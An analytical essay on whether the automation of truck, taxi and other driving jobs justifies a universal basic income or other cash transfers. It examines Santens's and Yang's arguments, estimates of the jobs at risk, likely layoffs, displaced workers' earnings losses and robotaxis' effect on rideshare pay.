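# Does the automation of driving jobs justify public cash transfers?

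## The argument and the policies it compares

A cash transfer is money that a government pays to people to spend as they like. The best-known proposal is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every individual with no income test or work requirement. Since 2015, American advocates of a UBI have used truck drivers as their leading example of why governments should pay one. They expect driverless vehicles, which operate on public roads with nobody aboard able to take over, to put millions of drivers out of work. Those drivers would be displaced workers, meaning people whose jobs disappear through no conduct or choice of their own.

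The familiar version of the argument comes from two advocates. Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for basic income, published an essay on self-driving trucks in 2015. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, then ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult. Yang has since turned to office workers, warning that millions of their jobs will disappear within 18 months, as Fore (2026) reports in *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose*. The trucking version is easier to check because it included headcounts, wages and dates.

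### From trucks to a monthly payment

Santens's argument in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck* starts from the number of people who work in trucking. He cites a trucking trade association's figures of 3.5 million professional truck drivers in the US and another 5.2 million people who worked in the industry but didn't drive. The drivers earned about $40,000 a year, which was more than 46 percent of tax filers earned, and most had no college education.

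Santens argued that trucking would automate quickly because trucks need only drive themselves on highways between cities, which is easier than driving in town, and because the companies that own the fleets will take any saving they can get. Linking trucks in pairs, with a driver only in the front one, would by itself halve the number of drivers. Daimler had put a self-driving truck on the road in Nevada in May 2015, with a driver still in the cab, and Santens thought the remaining barrier was legal. He expected massive disruption to start between 2020 and 2030. More than half of that period has passed, and about two million heavy-truck drivers are still at work.

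The second step in the essay's argument is that the loss of truckers' wages would also destroy towns that depend on them. Truckers stop to eat, rest and sleep, so restaurants and motels along the highways rely on their spending. Workers there then spend their own pay locally, which supports more jobs. Santens estimates that well over 10 million workers depend at least partly on truckers' incomes. His precedent is Glenrio, Texas, a town on Route 66 that emptied after the interstate bypassed it. Businesses in such towns could at least move to the new highway, but moving would not replace the customers lost to driverless trucks.

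Three years later Santens told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the damage would spread to businesses that depend on car ownership, parking, accidents and insurance. In the testimony, which he published as *Here's what I said about automated vehicles and basic income*, he said governments could not expect those who lost out simply to find new jobs with equal pay, hours and security.

Yang adopted both steps. In a chapter of his 2018 book *The War on Normal People*, published separately as *Self-Driving Vehicles*, he supposes that each of 3.5 million truckers spends $5,000 a year on the road, so roadside communities could lose $17.5 billion. He also writes that as many as 5.2 million people serve truckers at truck stops, diners and motels. Santens had used that number for the trucking industry's own non-driving staff, not counting roadside workers. Yang's two figures are also inconsistent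 with each other. Divided among 5.2 million workers, $17.5 billion is less than $3,400 each. If all of it went to wages of $35,000 a year, it would pay for 500,000 jobs. Lost spending by truckers can eliminate roadside jobs, but Yang's own spending assumption implies a first round of losses about a tenth of the size he gives.

Yang added manufacturing job losses as a precedent for what could happen to drivers. More than 5 million American manufacturing workers lost their jobs after 2000, and he blames automation for four-fifths of those losses. He cites a Labor Department survey in which 41 percent of the manufacturing workers displaced between 2009 and 2011 were still unemployed or had left the labor market. The economy was also weak in those years, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of automation. Yang expects truckers to fare similarly because their average age is 49, 94 percent are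 men, and most have no education beyond high school.

Andrew Yang told MIT Technology Review, in *Universal income vs. the robots* (2018), that he tended to focus on truck driving because people understand it, but he expected retail, call centers and fast food to follow. His estimates of job losses among drivers varied. In his first campaign interview, which WRAL TechWire carried in early 2018, he spoke of a million truckers out of work and gave them "five to 10 years." By May 2019, the figure was at least 3 million, according to Axios' *Andrew Yang promises to protect American trucking industry from automation*.

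His remedy was the "Freedom Dividend." On his campaign's policy page, Yang2020's *The Freedom Dividend*, he promised $1,000 a month to every American over 18, whatever their work status. In the 2018 interview, the payments had ended at 64. A 10 percent value-added tax, which is charged on sales at each stage of production, would raise much of the money. Yang2020's *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* explained that people already on some benefits would have to choose between those benefits and the cash.

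### Five premises

Neither man set the argument out step by step. Both move quickly from the trucks to the payment, and several separate claims go by on the way:

1. Driving employs very many people.
2. Machines will take over the driving quickly.
3. Displaced drivers will not find comparable work.
4. Cash helps those drivers more than the alternatives would.
5. The cash should go to everyone.

The conclusion that the automation of driving justifies a UBI depends on all five premises. If few people drove for a living, a small program would be enough. If the changeover took thirty years, the average driver, who is 49, would retire long before it ended, and young people could choose other work. If drivers quickly found new jobs at the same pay, they would have no lasting loss to compensate. Even a large, sudden and permanent loss would not favor cash if a training course or a public job would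 help the driver more for the same money.

Yang did argue for the premise about cash. He told MIT Technology Review that training programs would take years or even decades to work, while the government could redirect money much sooner. He also thought these programs mostly fail. *‘Creative destruction’ and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an article in the truckers' trade magazine Land Line, reports his calculation that government retraining helps 1 to 2 percent of displaced workers, because only 10 percent of workers are eligible and it works for at most 15 percent of those who enter. But a government willing to fund a UBI could also expand eligibility for these programs. Santens wanted drivers to learn new skills, but objected to making them fight through forms and officials for an income while they did.

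If everything in the argument holds except the claim that the cash should go to everyone, it still supports a weaker conclusion, that the government should pay cash to displaced drivers and perhaps to the roadside workers who lose their jobs with them. That would be a substantial policy, but not a UBI. Yang comes close to making the case for it himself. His book cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that automated freight would save $168 billion a year, which he says would cover drivers' $40,000 salaries to stay home and leave almost $100 billion over. That remainder assumes that about 1.75 million drivers stay home, since paying all 3.5 million would cost $140 billion and leave $28 billion. Either way, it is an argument for paying truckers. His campaign separately proposed doing so in Yang2020's *Trucking Czar*, with severance packages funded by a tax on the profits of self-driving trucks.

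Yang put the headline cost of the dividend at about $2 trillion a year, which would give $12,000 each to some 167 million people. Truck drivers would be about one in fifty of them, so justifying the dividend also requires a reason to pay the other forty-nine.

Yang gave several answers in an interview for Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018). One is that truckers are only an early case. He said that truck driving, clerical work, retail, food service and manufacturing together make up about half the workforce, and he expected all of them to shrink. This answer requires the claims about speed and lost prospects to hold for each of those occupations too, which evidence about trucks cannot settle. Another answer is that a payment to everyone needs no case managers to check who qualifies. He also called the money a dividend that citizens are owed as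 the owners of the country. That reason does not depend on whether trucks drive themselves, so a UBI might be justified even if the argument from driving fails.

Santens's main reason was different: when machines do the producing, people still need money to buy what the machines make, or the economy will stop working. On that view, the payment is mainly meant to sustain spending, and compensating people for lost jobs is secondary. His example of roadside towns supports universality on more practical grounds. A diner cook who loses shifts because there are fewer truckers would struggle to prove that automation was the cause, and would receive a UBI but not a payment limited to displaced drivers. Whether this justifies paying everybody depends on how many such people there are, and the $17.5 billion figure suggests far fewer than 5 million.

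### The policies

A *universal basic income* pays everyone the same amount, and the payment does not fall when a recipient takes a job or earns more. In Yang's example, a waitress who earns $18,000 would have $30,000 with the payment. Better-off recipients get the same amount, but they pay some or all of it back through the taxes that fund the scheme.

A *guaranteed income* is also a regular cash payment without a work requirement, but it may go only to some people, usually those on low incomes. It is meant to provide the same kind of income floor for less money by excluding people who do not need it. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, describes one such pilot in Jackson, Mississippi, that was to pay Black mothers $1,000 a month for a year.

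A *negative income tax* is a guaranteed income that shrinks by a set fraction of each dollar earned. With a guarantee *G* and a fraction *t*, a person earning *E* receives *G* − *tE*, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of *G*/*t*. If the guarantee is $12,000 and the fraction is one half, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 receives nothing. It directs money to low earners while ensuring that they always gain from earning more.

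*Retraining* is publicly funded teaching meant to move a worker into a different occupation. Its purpose is to restore the worker's lost earnings so that no continuing payment is needed. It can succeed only if the worker finishes the course and an employer then wants the new skill.

A *job guarantee* is a standing public offer of a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one. It replaces the lost job directly. Supporters also expect it to raise private-sector pay, because employers would have to match the public job's terms or lose staff. In the version The Century Foundation describes, those terms are $15 an hour and health care.

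*Wage insurance* temporarily pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower wage in a new job. This encourages them to accept a lower-paid job soon instead of holding out for one like the last. Workers who don't find a new job receive nothing.

Advocates often fail to distinguish the first three. The Century Foundation counts a negative income tax as one form of UBI. Yang2020 lists Martin Luther King Jr., Milton Friedman and Richard Nixon among those who championed versions of UBI, but in the passages it quotes, King asks for a guaranteed income, Friedman for a negative income tax, and Nixon for an income floor for families that cannot support themselves. All three can be cited in favor of cash, but Friedman's and Nixon's proposals would not give it to everyone.

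### An example driver

One example helps compare the policies. A US truck driver earns $57,000 a year before displacement and $43,000 after, a loss of $14,000 a year, about a quarter of the old wage.

The first figure is close to the median wage for heavy-truck drivers, which was $57,440 in May 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. By May 2025 the median was $28.19 an hour, or about $58,640 over a full-time year of 2,080 hours (BLS, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026), so the first figure is about 3 percent low. Drivers who work for trucking companies, rather than for manufacturers or wholesalers with their own trucks, earn slightly more, with a 2025 median of $60,320 (BLS, *Truck Transportation*). These wage surveys exclude overtime pay and the self-employed, who hold about 7 percent of heavy-truck jobs.

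The second figure is roughly what a delivery driver earns. The median was $42,770 in May 2024, and light-truck drivers, the nearest category in the newer data, made about $44,870 a year later. Using 2025 figures for both jobs would put the loss at $13,770, so using the older ones makes little difference. It is an assumption that a displaced trucker would find a job at this pay, and some would do worse. Heavy-truck drivers' pay also varies a good deal, and the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $38,640 in 2024. For them, a delivery job at the median wage would be a raise.

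## Counting the driving jobs at risk and the speed of loss

The US had about 4.85 million driving jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and fewer than half were in heavy trucks. The bureau also projects how many drivers in each occupation will stop working or change occupations in an average year. Employers can cut jobs without dismissing anyone if enough drivers are leaving anyway, so the number of drivers automation would displace depends on both the number of jobs and the number of departures.

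| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Drivers leaving per year | Projected growth, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer trucks | 2,235,100 | 228,700 | 4.0% |
| Light trucks | 1,079,800 | 112,300 | 7.3% |
| Driver/sales workers | 451,500 | 47,300 | 8.8% |
| School buses | 387,300 | 60,900 | 0.2% |
| Shuttles and chauffeured cars | 243,900 | 34,600 | 6.7% |
| Taxis | 204,000 | 20,300 | 11.1% |
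| Transit and intercity buses | 158,800 | 20,200 | 4.3% |

Santens and Yang both spoke of 3.5 million truck drivers. The official figures come near that number only if they include drivers of vans and other light trucks, along with driver/sales workers, who deliver goods such as restaurant meals and often sell them too. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, blame inflated counts like this on a misunderstanding of the federal system for classifying occupations. The error matters because the argument about trucks rests on long highway trips, which van drivers rarely make. They spend much of the day finding the right door, carrying parcels to it and dealing with whoever answers, and a self-driving van would still need somebody to do that.

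Bus drivers also have duties besides driving. On a school bus the driver is usually the only adult aboard, and few districts would send sixty children out without one. Taxis are much better suited to automation, because passengers get in and out by themselves and can pay through an app. Waymo's driverless taxis already carry paying passengers on city streets. Yet the bureau projects faster job growth for taxi drivers than for any other group in the table, which seems unlikely if robotaxis keep spreading.

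Platform drivers, who find passengers or deliveries through an app, are hard to include in a count of jobs because they are usually not employees and many drive part-time or alongside other work. Competition from robotaxis would leave them with fewer or worse fares, and some would give up driving. Layoff statistics would not record these losses, and the drivers would probably not qualify for a program that required proof of a lost job.

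### Which truck drivers a machine could replace

Developers are trying to automate long-haul trucking. It is easier to automate than short-haul but accounts for a minority even of heavy-truck driving jobs, according to a publisher's summary of Gittleman and Monaco's research, *New study suggests automation will not wipe out truck-driving jobs* (2019). Short-haul drivers make more stops, spend more time on local streets and have more to do when they arrive.

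*Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), the slides for a talk about an earlier study for the US Department of Transportation, estimates that about 528,000 long-haul drivers are at risk, or 29 percent of all heavy-truck drivers. Trucking companies employed about 881,000 heavy-truck drivers, of whom 51.5 percent were long-haul. Manufacturers, retailers and other businesses with their own trucks employed another 920,000, of whom only 8.1 percent were long-haul. But both long-haul percentages come from Gittleman and Monaco, who took them from a federal vehicle survey conducted in 2002, before online shopping had changed how companies move freight.

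In *Driverless?*, Viscelli (2018) estimated a much lower number of jobs at risk, 294,000. Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed engineers, trucking companies and drivers about how companies would use the technology, and compared six scenarios. In one, a driver sleeps in the back while the truck drives itself on the highway. In another, an operator in an office steers the truck through towns by remote control. In a third, one human driver leads a line of driverless trucks.

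He thought the most likely version would use transfer hubs, which are yards near highway exits on the edges of cities. A local driver collects a loaded trailer from a warehouse and leaves it at the hub. A driverless truck hauls it along the interstate to another hub, perhaps 500 miles away, and a second local driver takes it to the customer. Human drivers still handle the crowded streets and most of the customer's paperwork, and only the long, fairly predictable drive between cities is automated.

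Viscelli then looked for jobs where this would pay, which he took to be those with long stretches of highway, few duties other than driving, and employers big enough to buy the trucks and learn to run them. No dataset counts such jobs, so he estimated their number from revenue. Large carriers that haul full trailers of ordinary dry goods took in $30.5 billion a year, at about $174,000 per driver, which implies 175,000 drivers. The same method gave 36,000 for refrigerated freight. He added 51,000 drivers who haul freight between the terminals of "less-than-truckload" companies, which put several customers' shipments in one trailer, and up to 32,000 who do similar work for parcel companies such as UPS.

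Much of the gap between 294,000 and 528,000 exists because Viscelli counted only large companies. His figure for dry goods covers just 86 carriers and leaves out businesses that haul their own freight. He excluded small carriers because they would struggle to afford driverless trucks, but he also expected some of them to go out of business or sell to larger rivals. Drivers also lose their jobs to automation when a competitor with driverless trucks undercuts their employer and puts it out of business. His figure of 294,000 is a reasonable estimate of the jobs that machines would take over directly, but it is probably too low to include everyone who would lose work.

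### Hours, tasks and jobs

Some of the largest estimates are based on hours of work. Federal shipment records for 2017 suggest that on truck trips of more than 150 miles, the highway portion takes up about 94 percent of drivers' hours, including legally required rest breaks. Driverless trucks could take over that whole share if they could run on every highway in all weather, but only about 10 percent of drivers' hours if they ran only in and between the sunny southern states where companies were testing them. Published estimates of the number of long-haul drivers run from about 300,000 to 550,000, so between about 30,000 and a little over 500,000 jobs would be at risk. Most of that range depends on where and in what weather the trucks can operate.

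Automating those hours would not always eliminate the jobs, because drivers also do other tasks, and many forecasts don't account for this. A driver who spends two days on the interstate for every few hours in town would have little left to do if a machine did the highway driving, and the employer could give the rest to somebody local. A driver who spends half the day unloading would still be needed. Gittleman and Monaco expect demand for the non-driving tasks to continue, and they add that complex rules on how trucks may operate also limit the technology. Treating hours as jobs is least misleading for long-haul work, which involves little besides highway driving, but it would badly overstate the losses if applied to all 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers.

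In 2017, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, said driverless trucks could eliminate 50 to 70 percent of truck-driving jobs in the US and Europe by 2030, one of the most alarming forecasts. Even a 50 percent loss would eliminate about 1.1 million heavy-truck driving jobs in the US. That is twice the number of long-haul drivers in the Department of Transportation's study, so the forecast could come true only if driverless trucks also took over much of the local work.

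### The jobs that automation creates

Net losses would be smaller than any of these figures if automation also creates work. Each transfer hub needs people to couple trailers, fuel the trucks and inspect them before they leave, and the sensors need maintenance. Viscelli thought people might also operate trucks remotely when bad weather or a confusing situation stopped them. The largest group of new workers would be local drivers carrying trailers to and from the hubs, and he projected more than 100,000 of these jobs. Over 15 to 25 years, he expected several hundred thousand new jobs in local trucking and home delivery, possibly more than automation would remove.

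The shipment records suggest the opposite. Even if cheaper trucking increased demand for freight by half, the extra local driving would make up for only about 5 percentage points of the lost hours, because nearly all the additional driving would also be on highways. The two results differ partly because much of the growth that Viscelli predicted comes from online shopping, which would create delivery jobs whether or not a machine drives the truck between cities. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the same trend to support employment in transportation and warehousing, which it projects will grow by 3.1 percent between 2025 and 2035. Displaced truckers could take these jobs, but driverless trucks would not have created them.

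Viscelli was more worried about the quality of the new jobs than about their number. About 83,000 of the 294,000 jobs at risk are at less-than-truckload and parcel companies, and these are among the best jobs in trucking. Many of the drivers belong to unions, few quit, and average pay was about $69,000 at less-than-truckload companies and $60,000 at parcel companies. The other 211,000 are full-truckload jobs, which paid between $47,000 and $54,000 and often kept drivers away from home for weeks.

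Viscelli expected work at the hubs to resemble the existing job of hauling containers out of seaports. Surveys of more than 2,000 port drivers found that they worked 59 hours a week on average. Employees earned $35,000 a year, but most drivers were independent contractors, who earned less than $29,000 before taxes and often had no health insurance. Delivery drivers averaged about $35,600. All of these wages are from the 2010s, but only the gaps between them matter here. The example driver's $43,000 job after displacement is in delivery, the kind of work that Viscelli expected to grow most.

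He didn't think any of this was inevitable. He wanted stricter rules on who counts as a contractor, and he thought having one human driver lead a line of trucks could preserve better long-distance jobs than the hubs would. But the developers he spoke to were mostly pursuing the hubs.

The hubs could also replace some of the roadside work that Santens and Yang worried about. Truck stops employ about 70,000 people, and staffing the hubs might take a similar number. But the new jobs would be on the edges of cities, so they would be little help to people who work at truck stops far from a city, or to the many truckers who live in rural areas.

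### What has happened since the forecasts

Forecasters in the 2010s mostly expected driverless trucks too soon. Experts surveyed before Viscelli's report thought trucks would probably begin driving themselves on highways between 2018 and 2024. In the most aggressive timeline Viscelli considered realistic, trucks might run without a driver in pilot programs by 2021, a few advanced fleets would operate between hubs in the Southwest by 2025, and several thousand driverless trucks would be at work by 2028.

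The actual milestones came late and were small at first. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* lists three. In November 2021 Gatik, a developer of self-driving delivery trucks, was running a 7.4-mile route for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas. In December 2024 its competitor Kodiak delivered sand to oil and gas sites in the Permian Basin with no safety driver, though on private roads. In May 2025 Aurora operated driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. Of the three, only Aurora's service involved long highway trips on public roads, the kind of work the job forecasts cover. Its timing fits the end of Viscelli's second stage, so his most aggressive timeline was roughly right about when commercial service would start.

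A driverless trucking service can start long before it replaces many drivers. A truck that runs around the clock can do the highway driving of about two people, because the law limits each driver to 11 hours at the wheel a day. If 5,000 such trucks were on the road, in line with Viscelli's projection for 2028, they would replace about 10,000 drivers, less than 5 percent of the number who leave heavy trucking every year. The International Transport Forum's range now looks unrealistic, because it would require more than a million American jobs to disappear in about four years.

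However, slow progress so far is weak evidence about the 2030s. The Department of Transportation's study assumed that making a truck driverless would cost $100,000 at first and eventually $50,000. Lidar, the laser sensor that many driverless vehicles use to detect their surroundings, has dropped in price for passenger cars from $75,000 in 2015 to as little as $500. Sensors for trucks need a longer range and cost more, but their prices are falling too.

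The experts also underestimated the speed of automation. Nearly everyone Viscelli interviewed in 2018 thought that safe and reliable local driving was decades away, but robotaxis were operating on city streets within a few years. A tractor-trailer is much harder to maneuver than a car, so this does not mean that local trucking is about to be automated too. But the hub model assumes that humans will keep the local driving. Many warehouses are within a few miles of an interstate, on wide industrial roads with no pedestrians. If driverless trucks can manage those few miles, they can skip the hubs and drive directly between warehouses. Of Viscelli's six possibilities, this one would eliminate the most jobs by far, and many of the local jobs that were supposed to absorb displaced drivers would never appear.

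### When lost jobs become layoffs

Automation would eliminate 60,000 long-haul jobs a year if it removed 300,000 over five years, or about 167,000 a year if it removed 500,000 over three. Around 228,700 people leave heavy trucking annually, 100,400 to stop working and 128,300 to change occupation. Both rates of loss are below that total, but this alone does not show that layoffs could be avoided.

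That conclusion is hasty, because most of the people leaving are not long-haul drivers. About 10 percent leave each year. If drivers in the at-risk jobs leave at the same rate, only 30,000 of the initial 300,000 would leave in the first year, so employers would have to lay off another 30,000. The number leaving would fall as the workforce shrank. Over the five years, about 90,000 drivers would leave on their own and employers would lay off 210,000. In the faster case, 100,000 would leave and employers would lay off 400,000.

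| | 300,000 jobs over 5 years | 500,000 jobs over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost per year | 60,000 | 167,000 |
| At-risk drivers who leave anyway, first year | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Layoffs, first year | 30,000 | 117,000 |
| Layoffs, whole period | 210,000 | 400,000 |
| Departures per year elsewhere in heavy trucking | about 194,000 | about 174,000 |

Layoffs begin once automation removes more than about a tenth of the at-risk jobs in a year. Below that rate, companies can reduce their workforce enough by not hiring. A hiring freeze alone would halve the long-haul workforce in less than seven years.

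Laid-off drivers could also apply for the jobs that other truckers leave. In the slower case, an average of 42,000 drivers a year would compete for about 194,000 vacancies in the rest of heavy trucking, and most could probably stay in the occupation if they were willing to move or accept different work. Finding a job would be much harder in the faster case, where an average of 133,000 drivers a year would compete for about 174,000 vacancies, along with everyone who normally enters the trade. A driver who finds one of these jobs may earn less than before but would not be out of work for long.

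The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2021) study is far more reassuring than either case, mainly because it assumes a slower changeover. In its fast scenario, three-quarters of new truck purchases are driverless ten years after the technology becomes available, compared with 48 percent in the medium scenario and 19 percent in the slow one. Layoffs occur only in the fast scenario, during a single five-year period, and never exceed 11,000 in a year. Taylor and Waschik (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, give almost the same peak and conclude that layoffs "should not be a significant concern."

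Taylor and Waschik estimate that a long-haul tractor lasts about nine years, so companies replace roughly 11 percent of the fleet annually. They also assume that 10.5 percent of drivers leave the occupation each year. Even if every new truck were driverless from the first day, driverless trucks would enter the fleet at about the same rate as drivers leave. Adoption in their scenarios is much more gradual.

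Companies that bought driverless trucks quickly could cut jobs faster than they replaced vehicles, because one driverless truck can do the work of more than one driver. They might also scrap old trucks early if the savings were large enough. The departure rate may fall too, because more than half of the drivers who leave are changing occupation, which is harder when thousands of others with the same skills are also looking for work. If only those who stop working altogether left, the rate would fall to 4.4 percent, and job losses less than half as fast would be enough to cause layoffs.

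Adoption has also started later than Taylor and Waschik projected. In their scenario, companies start to adopt the technology in 2021 and layoffs begin in 2032. If Aurora's service in 2025 counts as the actual start, the same 11-year lag puts the first layoffs in about 2036, after many of today's older drivers have retired.

Layoffs would fall unevenly on good and bad jobs. At large full-truckload carriers, annual turnover was 95 percent in 2017. Some of those drivers moved to other trucking companies, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count as leaving the occupation, but many quit trucking for good. At one large carrier that researchers studied, half of new hires left within about 27 weeks. A company like that could eliminate most of its driving jobs in a year or two just by closing its training schools.

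Less-than-truckload companies lose only about 7 percent of their drivers a year. Among the 51,000 who drive between terminals, that is fewer than 4,000 people, so rapid automation would soon force the companies to lay off drivers who had expected to stay until retirement. Viscelli thought these companies would adopt driverless trucks later than the full-truckload carriers, and some have unions that can bargain over the change. If automation came quickly anyway, the drivers most likely to be laid off would be those with the best pay and the most years in the job.

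## Measuring what a displaced driver loses

Workers also lose more from a layoff the longer they have been in the job. Greenstone and Looney (2011) write that the largest and most persistent losses fall on people who had spent many years with an employer before it closed, moved abroad or eliminated their positions. That description would fit a veteran driver at a less-than-truckload company, but not someone who joined a full-truckload carrier six months ago.

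### How economists measure the loss

Economists measure what displaced workers lose by following them for many years and comparing their earnings with those of similar workers who kept their jobs. Comparing a worker's pay just before and just after a layoff can be misleading. Pay in the old job might have kept rising, or it may already have been falling, because companies in trouble often cut hours before they cut staff. Economists usually study mass layoffs, such as plant closures, because these include good workers, while a worker dismissed alone may have been a poor one whose pay would have suffered anyway.

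In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) applied this method to Pennsylvania workers, using administrative records of their earnings and information about their employers. Long-serving workers who left distressed firms later earned about 25 percent less each year than they otherwise would have. Their losses began before they left. The size of the loss varied little by age and sex, but more by local labor market and former industry.

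Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up workers' lost earnings over 20 years. They discounted future losses at 5 percent a year, so a dollar lost a year from now counts as about 95 cents. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8 percent. For a driver on $57,000, those losses would be about $80,000 and $160,000. Drivers displaced by automation during a recession could therefore lose twice as much as those displaced in good times.

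The men in that sample were under 50 and had been in their jobs for at least three years, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*. Many truckers don't stay that long, and losing a job they were about to quit would cost them little. The method also measures the loss against people who stayed employed, whereas many truckers would have left the occupation anyway. So a 25 percent loss is probably too high for most full-truckload drivers, though it may be about right for long-serving drivers at less-than-truckload and parcel companies.

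Workers displaced in Washington state during the Great Recession were still earning 16 percent less after five years than workers who had kept their jobs. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Woodbury 2020) attributes such losses mainly to lower hourly wages, which fell at the time of the layoff and recovered slowly if at all. Losing an employer that paid unusually well accounted for only 11 percent of the lost earnings. Most of the rest seems to come from losing a job that happened to suit the worker, or from having skills that were useful in the old job but not in the new one.

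The employer may matter more in trucking. Less-than-truckload companies pay much more than full-truckload carriers, though their drivers do much the same work on the highway. A driver who moved from a less-than-truckload company to a full-truckload carrier would lose that extra pay despite having the same skills.

A trucker who finds another trucking job can still use their commercial license and experience. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* distinguishes displaced workers who stay in their occupation from those who switch, because their earnings recover differently. The faster automation comes, the more truckers would have to switch.

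### What happened to telephone operators

Most of the workers in these studies lost their jobs while the same kind of job still existed at other companies. Drivers might lose the occupation itself, as American telephone operators did in the 1920s and 1930s. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. It usually converted a smaller city all at once.

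Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that cities converted at different times. They dated the first conversion in 332 cities from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles, then compared outcomes there with outcomes in cities that still had operators. They tracked individual women from one census to the next using family trees from a genealogy website, since many had married and changed their names. They matched each operator with working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighborhood.

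Women who were operators when their city converted were less likely to be working ten years later than the women they were matched with, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, but others, especially the older ones, left the workforce.

The next generation did much better. After a conversion, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Those jobs had made up about 2 percent of young women's employment, yet the share of young women in work did not fall. More became typists and secretaries, at similar wages, and more took lower-paid jobs in food service. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for the workers who had become available. Young women adjusted less well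 in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

If trucking follows the same pattern, the lasting harm will fall mainly on people who already drive for a living, and their children will do other work. That supports aid to one generation of drivers, which is much less than the permanent payment Santens and Yang proposed.

But truck drivers are more like the older operators than the typical one. Operators were mostly young women in an entry-level job, and many would have stopped working within ten years anyway. The typical trucker is a middle-aged man with no education beyond high school. Taxi drivers can be similar. *Metabolic syndrome and carotid plaque in Chinese taxi drivers* surveyed nearly 6,000 drivers in Beijing. Their average age was 49, 86 percent were men, and only 19 percent had a high-school education.

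Displaced drivers may lose more than average. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) followed Chinese households as factories installed industrial robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in workers' exposure to robots reduced employment by 7 percent and hourly earnings by 8 percent. The effects were concentrated among less educated workers and were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers. This need not contradict the Pennsylvania result that age and sex matter little, because that result concerns the earnings of long-serving workers who left distressed firms. An older driver might take the same pay cut as a younger one and still be more likely to give up work.

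Driverless trucks are arriving route by route, so drivers have more warning than telephone operators whose exchange converted overnight. But the drivers' alternatives are probably worse. Office work was growing in the cities where operators lost their jobs, while many truckers live far from where new driving jobs would appear.

### Robotaxis and platform drivers' pay

Robotaxis offer more direct evidence because they already compete with human drivers in several cities. Any harm to platform drivers would appear in their hourly pay and working hours rather than in layoffs.

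Drivers describe large losses. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union claimed in August 2026 that members had seen lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025. The union had no hard data and relied on complaints and earnings screenshots that drivers shared in a group chat, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). Some Atlanta drivers had told a local television station that their earnings had halved, according to *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half* (Dukes, 2026). In Austin, some drivers interviewed for The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* described drops of 30 to 40 percent.

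The measured losses are much smaller than those drivers reported. Gridwise (2026), whose app tracks drivers' trips and earnings, compared five cities that have robotaxis with the whole country. Trips per hour fell by 5.3 percent in the robotaxi cities and by 2.6 percent nationwide over the year to the end of 2025. Hourly pay before expenses and tips rose by about 2 percent nationwide, but fell by 3.7 percent in Los Angeles, 1.7 percent in San Francisco and 0.4 percent in Phoenix, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. Hourly pay did not fall in Atlanta or Austin, the two cities where drivers had reported heavy losses.

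Pay data for 15 large metropolitan areas, summarized in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, also show that drivers' hourly pay rose by about 1 percent in Atlanta, one of only three areas with an increase. Pay fell most in Denver, by nearly 8 percent, though Quartz reports that Waymo was still preparing to enter that city in 2026. Other causes can evidently reduce drivers' pay by more than robotaxis have so far. The Atlanta drivers may still be right about their own earnings, because a city's average hourly pay can hold steady while some drivers get far fewer trips, and the average leaves out anyone who has quit.

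Data for 2026 are more mixed. San Francisco drivers earned 16 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The median fare was unchanged at $16.95, but the platforms' fee per trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Uber and Lyft may be giving up some revenue to keep drivers, in which case drivers' earnings are protected only as long as the companies continue to do so. In Los Angeles, the platforms' fee rate fell by just 3 percent, and drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, as Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*.

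San Francisco's increase is also less impressive when compared with the national trend. Drivers' hourly pay rose 7.3 percent nationwide in the second of those two years alone, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*. Gridwise warns that comparing cities in this way cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from that of other changes.

Riders' receipts suggest that robotaxis are not taking all of their passengers from human drivers. In YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate among people who had started using Waymo and people who had never tried it. The Waymo users took more rides in total than before. However, there were only 268 of them, and they were unusually heavy users.

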